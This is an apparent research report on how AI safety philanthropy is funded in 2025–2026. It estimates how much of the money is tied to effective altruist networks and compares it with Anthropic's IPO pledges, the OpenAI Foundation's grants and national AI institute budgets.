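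The evidence on Longview and Macroscopic is weaker. Longview works on AI, nuclear weapons and the possible sentience of digital minds. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, works on AI misuse, AI welfare and animal welfare, among other things. Effective altruists favor these causes, but a funder can choose them without stating a commitment to the movement. If both funders belong in the broad-only group, the strict share falls to 72 percent for 2025 and 54 percent for 2026, and nearly all of it comes from Coefficient.

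Most funders in the broad-only group qualify through shared donors and staff. BlueDot Impact, a training organization that began large-scale grantmaking in 2026, has raised $71 million, including at least $25.6 million from Coefficient. Dustin Moskovitz provided $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, or nearly half. Moskovitz, Tallinn and the LTFF were also among the first funders of Lightcone Commons, a new platform through which several donors jointly allocate grants. The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors, and Lowe Lundin, who led its AI grantmaking, later moved to EA Funds, an arm of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

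The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is harder to classify. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, founded it in 2023. Its main links to EA are that Coefficient recommends it to donors and that it makes some of its grants through Manifund. If both it and Astralis fall outside the broad rule, the share of money with no EA link in 2026 rises from 15 to 23 percent.

It seems more sensible not to count Schmidt Sciences as EA-linked, because the Schmidts own the money and the advisory board only advises. Read literally, however, the broad rule would count it, because its board for this work includes Zhang and Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI strategy at Coefficient until 2025. If having such an adviser is enough, every dollar in the 2025 column came from an EA-linked funder.

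The shares for each year can now be set side by side, though only the last two rows use the same list of funders.

| Year | Total ($m) | Coefficient's share | Strict EA share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119 | Not calculated | 81–95% |
| 2022 without the Future Fund | 87 | Not calculated | 73–93% |
| 2023 | 80 | 57% | 63% |
| 2024 | 245 | 69% | 83% |
| 2025 | 566 | 72% | 88% |
| 2026 (expected) | 1,852 | 54% | 70% |

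### What the fall in 2026 depends on

Without the $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation, the expected total for AI safety in 2026 would be $1,602 million and the strict share would be 81 percent. The share that fits neither rule would be 1.9 percent, almost exactly what it was in 2025. This one foundation therefore accounts for 11 of the 18 percentage points by which the strict share falls, and for nearly all of the growth in money from outside EA networks.

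Most of the other 7 points come from Astralis and may not reflect a real change. Manifund lists $100 million for Astralis in 2026 but has no figure for 2025, although the foundation raised and spent more than $30 million in its first eighteen months, some of it possibly in 2025. If both Astralis and the OpenAI Foundation are removed from 2026, the strict share is 87 percent, about the same as the year before.

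The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience" and planned to invest over $1 billion across all its programs within a year. Manifund based the $250 million estimate on those two statements. By November the foundation had still not named the recipients, and only three people were publicly listed on the AI resilience team. The program also covers biological threats, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, so some of the money may go to work that most people in the field would not call AI safety.

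If the foundation gives only the $130 million, the strict share for 2026 is 75 percent, and 9 percent of the money fits neither rule. But the foundation could give more than $250 million, because it has a very large asset to draw on and is hiring a program officer for AI model safety.

### How concentrated the money is

The strict share combines four funders, but a grantee may care more about how many separate funders it can turn to. Economists measure market concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' shares. The result is 1 if a single firm has the whole market, and it approaches 0 if thousands of firms have tiny shares. For grants, it is the probability that two dollars picked at random come from the same funder.

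For 2025 the calculation is

(409² + 60² + 35² + 30² + 15² + 10² + 6² + 1.2²) / 566.2² = 173,368 / 320,582 ≈ 0.54.

Coefficient alone contributes 0.52 of this. Dividing 1 by the result gives about 1.8, which means that the field's philanthropy in 2025, though it came from eight funders, was about as concentrated as if it had come from 1.8 funders of equal size.

The same calculation for 2026 gives 1,130,922 / 3,429,904 ≈ 0.33, the value that three equal funders would produce. Without the OpenAI Foundation it would be 0.42. Coefficient still contributes about 90% of the 2026 figure, so the figure fell mostly because Coefficient's share shrank, and much less because of changes among the other funders.

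The thirteen rows leave out many small donors. Trace, a database that Manifund also runs, tracks grants from more than 800 funders. However, AI assigned most of its cause labels, and its totals for funders that do not publish their donations are guesses. Including small donors would barely change the concentration figure. The Packard Foundation, one of the larger general-purpose US foundations, has made two grants totaling $450,000 to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, according to its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. A hundred more foundations giving that amount would increase the 2025 total by 8 percent.

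Moskovitz's money reaches grantees through three of the funders in the table, Coefficient, SFF and Lightcone Commons, so all three would be affected if he changed his mind. But different people choose the grants at each one. At Lightcone Commons, evaluators rank the projects and each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator, so an applicant whom Coefficient has turned down might still get some of Moskovitz's money there. The risk of relying on a single donor is therefore greater than the table suggests, but the risk of relying on a single gatekeeper is somewhat smaller.

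### How far errors could move the figures

Some money appears in two rows. Coefficient funds BlueDot, which also makes grants, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund sent $2.8 million through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026. Even if all the money from BlueDot and Manifund were counted twice, removing the duplicates would lower the 2026 total by only $19 million, or 1 percent. The overlap between Coefficient and Longview could be larger, because Coefficient refers donors to Longview's funds and both take credit for money they direct but do not own.

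Unpublished grants are a bigger problem. Coefficient's public database showed about $287 million in the two relevant funds for 2026, less than a third of the $1 billion expected. It omitted a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organization that Geoffrey Irving leads, and more than $70 million for Redwood Research. The database also generally excludes money that Coefficient directs for donors other than Good Ventures (Berger 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*). Most of the known omissions are Coefficient's, so including them would tend to raise the EA-linked share for years when the estimate relies on the database.

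The 2025 figure for Coefficient, by contrast, is too high. Manifund added $324 million from Coefficient's AI fund to $85 million from its Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund, which also pays for EA community work and other projects that aren't specific to AI. Coefficient's own figure for AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025 is $351 million. Using that figure lowers Coefficient's share from 72 to 69 percent and the strict share from 88 to 87 percent.

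Manifund describes the $1 billion for 2026 as an allocation to catastrophic risks in general, which would include pandemics. But Coefficient Giving says it is on track to commit over $1 billion to AI alone, and counts more than $150 million for biosecurity separately. What the figure covers therefore seems less of a concern than when the money will be spent. The Redwood money is for two years, and a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, is for three. Coefficient has also committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommended charities for 2026 (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). Together with the AI and biosecurity money, this exceeds the $2 billion that Smith reports as Coefficient's expected giving for the whole year, so part of the money may be for later years.

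If only $700 million of the $1 billion were for AI safety work in 2026, Coefficient's share would be 45 percent and the strict share 65 percent. The change is noticeable, but EA-linked funders would still supply most of the money.

Forecasts for the smaller funders have already proved unreliable. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) forecast $350 million from Longview, $30 million from SFF and $20 million from Lightcone Commons. By November Manifund had cut the Longview forecast to $200 million and raised the other two to $64 million and $45 million. The $350 million estimate came from doubling the $177 million by which Longview's published total grew in the first half of the year. The $200 million estimate comes from a target in hiring materials that Longview has since taken down, and it may be too low given the growth in the first half. Going back to $350 million would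 raise the 2026 strict share to 73 percent.

Manifund leaves several funders out of its table. The largest is the chipmaker Nvidia, which has promised computing power worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Counting this as $50 million a year would raise the 2026 share that fits neither rule from 15 to 17 percent. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, has run a fund of just over $10 million since 2023, with help from the Packard Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund now appears to be spending the last of its money.

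None of these corrections alone brings the strict share below half in either year. That would take several together, such as moving Longview and Macroscopic to the broad-only group and cutting Coefficient's 2026 figure by a third.

### Whether new donors have arrived

The July edition's compiler was struck that every large donor except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from people newly convinced of the problem.

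The November figures mostly support that observation. Five funders with zero or no figure for 2025 have expected amounts for 2026 totaling $416 million, including $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. Lightcone Commons and BlueDot are new as large grantmakers, but most of their known backers are not new donors. The German investor Jan Beckers promised €50 million over three to seven years through the GTR AI Safety Fund in September 2026, but he had been funding AI safety organizations since 2023. Some of Astralis's many donors might be new, but it does not publish what each one gives.

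New donors may also fail to give what they promise. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund found no sign of that money, and the announcement is no longer on the foundation's website.

The growth so far has therefore come largely from existing donors giving more, above all Good Ventures. By 2023, AI safety had received about 12 percent of all the money Open Philanthropy had given away. It received about a third of Coefficient Giving's funding in 2025 and may receive around half in 2026. In March 2026 Coefficient warned that its AI budget might not grow dramatically that year, but six months later it expected the budget to nearly triple. That change added about $600 million to the field's expected funding, more than all thirteen funders had given the year before.

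### Other people's money at Coefficient

Coefficient is becoming less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15 percent of the money it raised or directed in 2024, according to Berger, and about a fifth in 2025. Most of that money went to causes other than AI safety, but Coefficient also advises more than twenty individual donors who give significant amounts to the field. Its partnerships team grew from two people to ten in 2025.

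When these donors follow Coefficient's recommendations, the field gets money from more sources, but the same staff still judge which projects are good. The donors keep some control because they can refuse a recommendation. Berger says that outside donors have different preferences and that Coefficient cannot treat their money as interchangeable with Good Ventures'. He thinks it is increasingly wrong to see Coefficient as a single funder making decisions from the top.

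Outside donors matter most for work that Good Ventures will not fund. Coefficient Giving says that some conservative groups working on AI policy may not suit Good Ventures, which has also stopped funding work on digital sentience and several rationalist institutions. Because of these gaps, Coefficient believes it can usually find opportunities for other donors that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants.

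Many of Coefficient's leading grantees also want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. Suppose a policy group will take no more than half its budget from Good Ventures. If it raises $2 million elsewhere, it can accept up to $2 million from Good Ventures, and each further $1 million it raises allows it to accept up to $1 million more. Outside money then allows the group to accept more EA-linked money instead of replacing it. If the outside donors left, the group would have to refuse some of Good Ventures' money or abandon its rule, so it depends on those donors more than their share of its budget suggests.

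### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF, the grantmaker most explicitly linked to EA, closed in August 2026. It had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. It was tiny compared with Coefficient, but it gave many people and organizations their first funding. Its median AI safety grant was about $25,000, a tenth of Open Philanthropy's.

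The LTFF was never very independent of Open Philanthropy, which supplied about 40 percent of its money in 2022 and also employed its chair. In 2023 the two organizations set out to separate their staff, as *EA Funds organisational update* describes. The LTFF made between 100 and 200 grants a year until 2024 but only 20 in 2025, worth $1.2 million.

In *Closing the LTFF*, the fund's outgoing managers gave several reasons for stopping. Few other funders existed in 2017, but by 2026 others were making many grants for technical research, policy and career changes. The managers also had other work they thought was more valuable. Some of the grants they liked best, such as those to individuals, companies or projects close to politics, created legal trouble for the Centre for Effective Altruism or put its reputation and EA's at risk. The manager who wrote the announcement had begun to avoid grants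 that would be awkward for the Centre and did not want to keep doing so.

In this case the EA institution had limited what its own grantmakers could fund, and they responded by moving to other funding programs. About $2.8 million of the LTFF's remaining $3.7 million was to go to existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, where several of the same people help choose the grants. The other $0.9 million went to starting the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head and is also part of the Centre. It plans to make grants mostly below $150,000 to individuals and new organizations, and Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, is advising it.

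EA remains part of this area of the field after the closure, since the official replacement belongs to an EA organization. BlueDot has become a much larger source of small grants, having made 1,276 by November 2026, worth $9.2 million in total. That September, Coefficient handed BlueDot its program for people changing careers, along with money to run it. People who would once have applied to the LTFF now have more places to apply, but Coefficient, Moskovitz or the Centre for Effective Altruism backs most of them.

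## Whether donors made rich by technology and AI belong to effective altruist networks

Most of the technology money that has reached AI safety has passed through people or funds with EA ties, whether or not the donors call themselves effective altruists. The largest exception is the OpenAI Foundation, which had not named its AI safety grantees by November 2026. Anthropic's founders and employees may eventually give more than all current donors combined, but they have pledged their money to charity in general and have not said how much will go to AI safety.

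### What Anthropic's founders and employees have promised

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values that pledge at $112 billion at the offer price, or about 7.5 percent of the company. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that the company's value reached about $1.76 trillion on the first day and later fell closer to $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, the pledge would be worth about $75 billion.

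The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. That stake was worth $75 billion at the offer price and would be worth $50 billion if the company were valued at $1 trillion. According to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), Anthropic says that the fund, the founders' pledges and a program that matches employees' donations will together dedicate roughly a fifth of its shares to public benefit. Subtracting the fund and the founders' pledges leaves 7 or 8 percent for the employee program, about as much as the founders have pledged.

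Early employees had an unusually strong incentive to give. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic matched their donations three to one, so a gift of shares worth $1 million would have sent $4 million to charity. Roughly half of the staff take part in donation matching, but many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Manifund's list of AI safety funders, last updated less than three weeks before the share sale, does not include the founders, the employees or the fund.

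The Public Benefit Fund may give little to outside AI safety groups. Anthropic says that much of its public-benefit work, including AI safety research, will continue inside the company, and that the fund should allow other kinds of giving. It has suggested, for example, using the fund to respond to AI's effects on jobs, a problem to which it had already committed $200 million. It has also ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, which may exclude some AI policy groups.

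Anthropic will keep control of the fund, a limited liability company that it wholly owns. US law requires private foundations to spend a certain fraction of their assets every year and make their tax filings public, but neither rule applies to a company of this kind. Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, told AFP that with this structure "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary." According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the co-founder Jack Clark is Anthropic's head of public benefit. A safety group that took the fund's money might become less dependent on EA donors, but it would be financially tied to a company whose models it may want to criticize.

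Little is known about which causes the founders will fund with their own money. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that at least one of them would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings program for children. The philosopher Peter Singer sees their money as a rare chance to reduce extreme poverty, and Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy. Effective altruists favor both causes, so even if the founders followed EA's priorities, AI safety would have to compete for the money.

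Donors also often fail to give what they intend. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe," although he thinks the urgency around AI should make this generation act faster. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the value of leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. If donors gave that much, 5 percent of it would equal what Manifund's thirteen funders together expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

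### Whether Anthropic's wealth counts as EA money

Dario Amodei distanced himself from the effective altruist label in 2023, and Daniela Amodei did so in 2025. The collapse of FTX might explain this, but the Trump White House's sharp criticism of EA cannot, because it came later, in 2026.

At least two of Anthropic's founders were interested in comparing charities before effective altruism had its name. In a 2010 post for GiveWell, Dario Amodei wrote that an adult's death was "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death." Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, reposted the remark in 2026 as an example of the "insane beliefs" at Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, recalls that he and Amodei, then both doctoral students, once spent a car ride discussing "thoroughly investigating what kinds of charitable causes could do the most good." That interest is very close to how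 EA defines itself, but sharing it doesn't make someone a member of the movement. Neither man's remarks are evidence of what the other co-founders believe.

The evidence about employees is more general. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and that many also came from EA. Early employees usually hold the most shares, and at Anthropic they had the three-to-one match, so effective altruists may account for a larger proportion of employee giving than of the company's 5,300 staff. High participation in the match is poor evidence of EA sympathies, though, because such a generous offer would also attract people with no interest in the movement.

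The Amodeis' donations count as EA-linked under the broad rule because of their past ties to the movement, but not under the strict rule, because neither of them states a commitment to it. The choice of rule could have a large effect on future totals. If the co-founders gave away $112 billion evenly over twenty years, with a tenth going to AI safety, the field would receive $560 million a year from them. Adding this to the $1,852 million expected from the thirteen funders in 2026 would reduce the EA-linked share from 70 to 54 percent if the founders' money counted as outside EA, or raise it to 77 percent if it counted as EA-linked. If the company were worth $1 trillion, the founders would give AI safety about $370 million a year, and the share would be 59 or 75 percent, respectively.

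Some safety organizations may not want Anthropic's money. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded the standards group Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community." The Astralis Foundation refuses donations from major AI companies and their employees, according to Manifund. If other organizations adopt that rule, Anthropic's wealth could make part of the field much richer, while the rest would still depend on their current donors.

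### The AI shares that Moskovitz and Tuna gave away

The field's largest EA-linked donors have also owned part of Anthropic, so EA money and AI wealth cannot be fully separated. Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in the company. A spokesperson told *The New York Times* that he and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. The couple have not named the nonprofit, and outsiders cannot tell who controls the shares now or whether the proceeds will fund AI safety.

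Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies instead of making grants. On October 22, 2026, it announced that, by default, neither it nor Good Ventures will keep the shares, which will go to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a charity that pays for mosquito nets. AI safety companies still get the capital they need, and any gain in the value of their shares pays for malaria prevention. Coefficient wants to avoid having a financial interest in companies that would be affected by the AI policy work it funds. According to Manifund, AMF says that Coefficient expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in this way by the end of 2027, although the value of the shares is uncertain.

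The policy addresses the most obvious conflict of interest, but a weaker one may remain. Coefficient has given AMF grants for years, so if AMF made a large profit on AI shares, Coefficient might need to give it less and could spend the difference elsewhere. Coefficient also still picks the companies, so the policy makes it less dependent on the AI industry, but the companies it backs depend on it as much as before.

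### What the OpenAI Foundation has paid

The OpenAI Foundation is the wealthiest charity in the United States, but nearly all of its wealth is a stake in OpenAI. The foundation held about 26 percent of the company after the restructuring in October 2025, along with rights to more shares. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that the foundation's tax filing valued the equity at $140.2 billion and the additional rights at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025. The foundation started that year with about $14 million on hand and gave roughly $41 million to more than 200 organizations during it.

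The foundation's giving grew quickly in 2026. By late September it had announced seven commitments totaling $815 million across all its programs, approved more than $750 million in grants and paid out nearly $200 million, according to figures Manifund cites from the trade publication *Inside Philanthropy*. By early December it had approved $1 billion over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Times* report. If approved grants count, the foundation has met its goal of committing $1 billion within a year.

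Most of the grants the OpenAI Foundation has described in public are unrelated to AI safety. In April 2026 it announced $100 million for research on diseases such as Alzheimer's. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists 163 community nonprofits that received another $50 million. The foundation also has a $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation to improve city services.

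The money for AI safety will come from the AI resilience program, and Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists the safety of AI models as only one of the program's four areas. If the $130 million in grants that the foundation was finalizing in June were split equally among the four areas, model safety would get about $33 million, roughly half of what SFF expects to give in 2026. Using $33 million instead of Manifund's estimate of $250 million would raise the strict EA share of the field's philanthropy in 2026 from 70 to 80 percent. The equal split is only an assumption, and much of the program's work on biological threats and cybersecurity could also help prevent severe harm from AI.

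Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the program. He left the company's frontier research in March 2026 to do so, according to Sources' *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*. His publicly listed colleagues are Divya Siddarth and Dan Wattendorf, who leads the biological work. Michael Belinsky, who had led the AI safety program at Schmidt Sciences, joined the foundation in July. None of these roles is a tie to EA.

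Zaremba also explains the foundation's priorities without mentioning EA. He writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving the technical problem of alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. The foundation now considers this only one part of the task, he says, and he compares the rest to the fire departments, building codes and testing laboratories that made fire and electricity safer. But his plans for model safety include independent evaluators and alignment research, which EA-linked donors also fund. The OpenAI Foundation could therefore become an alternative funder for those donors' grantees.

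The foundation's closest link to the older AI safety community is Paul Christiano, who joined its board in September 2026. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he founded the Alignment Research Center, led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and has advised the US government on testing AI models. A critic commenting on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, a LessWrong post, called his worldview "the single biggest influence" on the strategy of Constellation, an AI safety hub. If one such board member counts as an EA link under the broad rule, the share of the field's expected 2026 money with no EA link falls from 15 percent to less than 2 percent. Counting the foundation's money this way puts too much weight on one person, especially since the announcement of his appointment is about overseeing OpenAI's safety practices and gives him no role in choosing grants.

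The foundation is tied much more closely to OpenAI than to EA. It controls the company, and its assets gain or lose value with the company's shares. An evaluator that tests OpenAI's models and replaced an EA-linked grant with one from the foundation would be taking money from the company's owner.

### Smaller funders and where their money comes from

The table covers six other sources of private money, based on Manifund's profiles. The amounts are not directly comparable because some of these funders publish what they have raised and others what they have given.

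| Funder | Source of money | Who runs it | Known AI safety giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy clients and donors to its funds | Simran Dhaliwal, chief executive | Over $60 million directed in 2025 |
| Macroscopic | Not stated; it does not seek donations | A staff of 17 | About $30 million in 2025 |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors, none dominant | A staff of 12 and two boards | Over $30 million in its first 18 months |
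| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors, not named | JueYan Zhang | Over 150 grants since 2023, from more than $30 million raised |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Jan Beckers, a technology investor | Jan and Lisa Beckers | Grants since 2023, amounts unpublished |
| Navigation Fund | Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur | McCaleb's foundation | None confirmed |

Longview mainly advises donors, so its own ties to EA don't show what its clients believe. The barrister Natalie Cargill founded it in 2018. It designs giving strategies for people who donate at least $1 million a year, and donors giving more than $100,000 can use its private funds. Its Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organizations in its first nine months. A client may be a committed effective altruist or may simply want expert help with an unfamiliar subject.

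The $100 million expected from Macroscopic in 2026 probably overstates its AI safety giving. Macroscopic says it will give up to that amount across all its areas, including animal welfare and what it calls reason and democracy. If only half goes to AI safety, the field's strict EA share falls by less than one percentage point, because the total shrinks along with Macroscopic's giving. Ruairí Donnelly, Jonas Vollmer, David Althaus and Daniel Kestenholz founded the organization in 2019, and it has also operated as the Center for Emerging Risk Research and as Polaris Ventures. Its choice of causes is still the only evidence tying it to EA.

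The case that Astralis belongs to EA networks is even weaker. It rests largely on Lowe Lundin's move to EA Funds, and a departing employee's next job is little evidence about a foundation's donors. Astralis supports AI safety and governance work in Europe and Asia, including the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. In August 2026 it said it had "mobilized" more than $60 million and hoped to reach about $100 million by the end of the year. These figures may include money it has raised but not yet paid out.

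The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has about one full-time employee, so its founder, JueYan Zhang, probably has a great deal of influence over its grants. Manifund's grants database puts the fund's total giving at an estimated $47 million but itemizes only 9 percent of it. The fund also backs the Alignment Project, a pool of more than £27 million run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, alongside others including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences. Although the fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, it can evidently also work with companies and governments.

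Jan Beckers is the best example of a technology donor who has entered the field without a documented tie to EA. He is an investor who founded the Berlin firm BIT Capital. He and his sister Lisa set up a foundation in 2023, which has supported organizations including Apollo Research, which tests AI models, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative. His new pledge is between €7 million and €17 million a year. Astralis's homepage quotes Beckers, but his own foundation takes applications and chooses its grantees itself. Lisa Beckers said at the launch that the field needs "more independent capital."

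The technology company Mercor, another new donor, committed $5 million to safety research in September 2026, with awards going to institutions in the United States and the United Kingdom. Together, Beckers's fund and Mercor's are small compared with the $600 million that Coefficient expects to add to its AI spending in a single year.

Funding that has only been announced should not count as evidence that the field is independent of EA. If McCaleb's Navigation Fund had given the $20 million a year it promised, for example, it would have been the largest funder without an EA link in 2025, ahead of Schmidt Sciences, which gave $10 million.

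### When an outside donor uses an EA-linked adviser

A donor who knows little about AI safety can hire an adviser to study the field, write a giving strategy and recommend grants. The donor then decides which grants to make. Giving to a pooled fund takes less work but gives the donor less control, because the fund's staff usually choose the grantees. Coefficient offers advice to people giving more than $250,000 a year, and in October 2026 it appointed Joe Huston to expand this service for major philanthropists.

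A chip designer with no history in EA might want to spend $20 million a year on reducing the risk of an AI disaster and ask an EA-linked advisory group where to send it. If the group closed, she would probably find another adviser and keep giving. The field does not depend on EA for her money, but EA-linked staff control which organizations she hears about. If she had instead planned to build an opera house until the group persuaded her that AI was more urgent, the field might not have received her money without EA.

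In both cases, a safety group has to impress the same adviser to get a grant. The money is therefore EA-linked in the sense of control, however the donor sees herself. It is EA-linked in the sense of dependence only if the adviser persuaded her to fund AI safety. A donor's later behavior can help to distinguish the two cases. One who regularly rejects recommendations, consults advisers with different views or keeps funding the field after leaving the adviser is more independent than one who approves every proposal.

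If Longview's money is classified by owner instead of adviser, and none of its clients are effective altruists, the field's strict share falls from 88 to 78 percent for 2025 and from 70 to 60 percent for 2026. Some of the clients may well be effective altruists, so the true figures by owner are probably somewhere in between.

Anthropic's employees do not have to use an EA-linked adviser. The company works with providers of donor-advised funds, charitable accounts from which donors can recommend grants over time. One provider is Daffy, whose chief executive, Adam Nash, expects AI workers to give faster than earlier generations did. These providers handle the transfer of shares and the tax paperwork, but the employee chooses the charity and could support a university laboratory or send everything to an EA fund.

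Employees with demanding jobs and sudden wealth are still likely to want help giving their money away, and much of the specialist help is in EA-linked organizations. Kumar Garg, who runs the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard." Coefficient has 43 grantmaking staff on its AI teams, and Longview has 10 people in its AI program. The OpenAI Foundation had named three people working on AI resilience by November, and Manifund estimates that two people at Schmidt Sciences work on AI safety. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that there was plenty of room for other organizations and that he did not expect Coefficient to be "overwhelmingly dominant." Unless those other organizations hire quickly, EA-linked staff will probably advise on much of the new AI safety money when Anthropic's employees can begin to give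 in 2027.

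## Government and company spending compared with philanthropy

The British, American and Canadian government institutes for studying advanced AI will probably cost $140 million to $180 million a year in total. That is 7 to 10 percent of the $1,852 million the field's main philanthropic funders are likely to give in 2026. AI companies may well spend more on safety than any philanthropist, although no audited figure exists.

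Almost none of this government and company spending comes from EA donors, so including it makes the field look less dependent on them. But most of it pays for governments' and companies' own staff, so a nonprofit that relies on a grant from Coefficient Giving can apply for very little of it.

### The national institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute is by far the largest of the three. It describes its work as testing leading AI systems before release, informing policymakers, and researching solutions in-house and through grants. The government's 2025 spending review gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The government's review set day-to-day budgets for three years and capital budgets for four, so the institute has between £60 million and £80 million a year. At the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*,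 this is $80 million to $107 million.

In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million without saying over what period it would be spent, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread over the same three or four years, the money would bring the institute's budget to between $121 million and $161 million a year. If it were all spent in one year, that year's budget could reach $268 million, about a quarter of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI in 2026.

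The extra £120 million was only part of what the Treasury announced under the heading "AI Security." It also promised £165 million for defenses against biological threats, £60 million for a cyber defense program and £70 million for a center that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The four items add up to £415 million, or about $557 million, almost as much as Manifund's thirteen funders gave to AI safety in 2025. But the total is weak evidence that governments have overtaken philanthropists, because most of the money is for using AI to defend against other threats, and very little would pay for research on whether advanced AI systems will do what people intend.

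The American institute, a division of the Commerce Department, is much smaller. It recently changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. That implies a British budget of about $80 million, which matches the lower estimate before the new money.

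CAISSI has also had an unstable year. The government hired and fired a director within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The center stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science and cyber advisers. Critics told the Associated Press they feared the center might soften its findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring it more money.

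The British institute is also moving closer to the head of government. It will become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly. In both countries, elected leaders and their advisers control the money. They don't need EA's approval, but they can change their minds faster than a foundation usually does. Given CAISI's difficulties, it is hard to imagine an American evaluation nonprofit giving up its philanthropic grants to rely on the center.

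The other institutes are unlikely to change the comparison much. Canada launched its AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million for five years, or about US$7 million a year. If the Japanese and Singaporean institutes each cost as much, the three would add about US$21 million a year. The European Union's AI Office is harder to compare because it enforces the AI Act as well as studying the risks of advanced models, so its whole budget would overstate what it spends on safety.

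### A government fund with private backers

The British institute's Alignment Project gives researchers money and computing power to work on alignment. The fund is worth more than £27 million ($36 million), including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the government press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. According to Manifund, the backers also include Amazon's cloud computing business and Halcyon Futures, which starts and funds new safety organizations.

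The mix of funders was deliberate. Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, said the project would bring together "governments, industry, philanthropists, VC [venture capital] and researchers," as Greenberg reported for the technology site Digit. No one has published what each backer gave, so the government's contribution is unknown. Subtracting OpenAI's money leaves at most about £21 million from the government, so counting the whole fund as government spending overstates the government's part by at least a quarter, and perhaps by far more.

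Counting the Alignment Project separately would also count some money twice. The government's contribution probably comes out of the institute's budget. Another backer, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, already has its own row among the philanthropic funders and counts as part of EA networks under the broad rule. A researcher with an Alignment Project grant could therefore be funded partly by the government, partly by OpenAI and partly by a donor with EA ties, and might not know how much comes from each.

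The same problem arises with a 2026 call for research on multi-agent safety, which concerns the risks of many AI systems interacting. Manifund lists its funders as Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google's philanthropic arm, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, a British government research agency. Together they offered up to $10 million. As more funders pool their money like this, it will get harder to say what share of the field each kind of donor pays for, though one can still ask who chooses the grantees.

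### AI Forge and American universities

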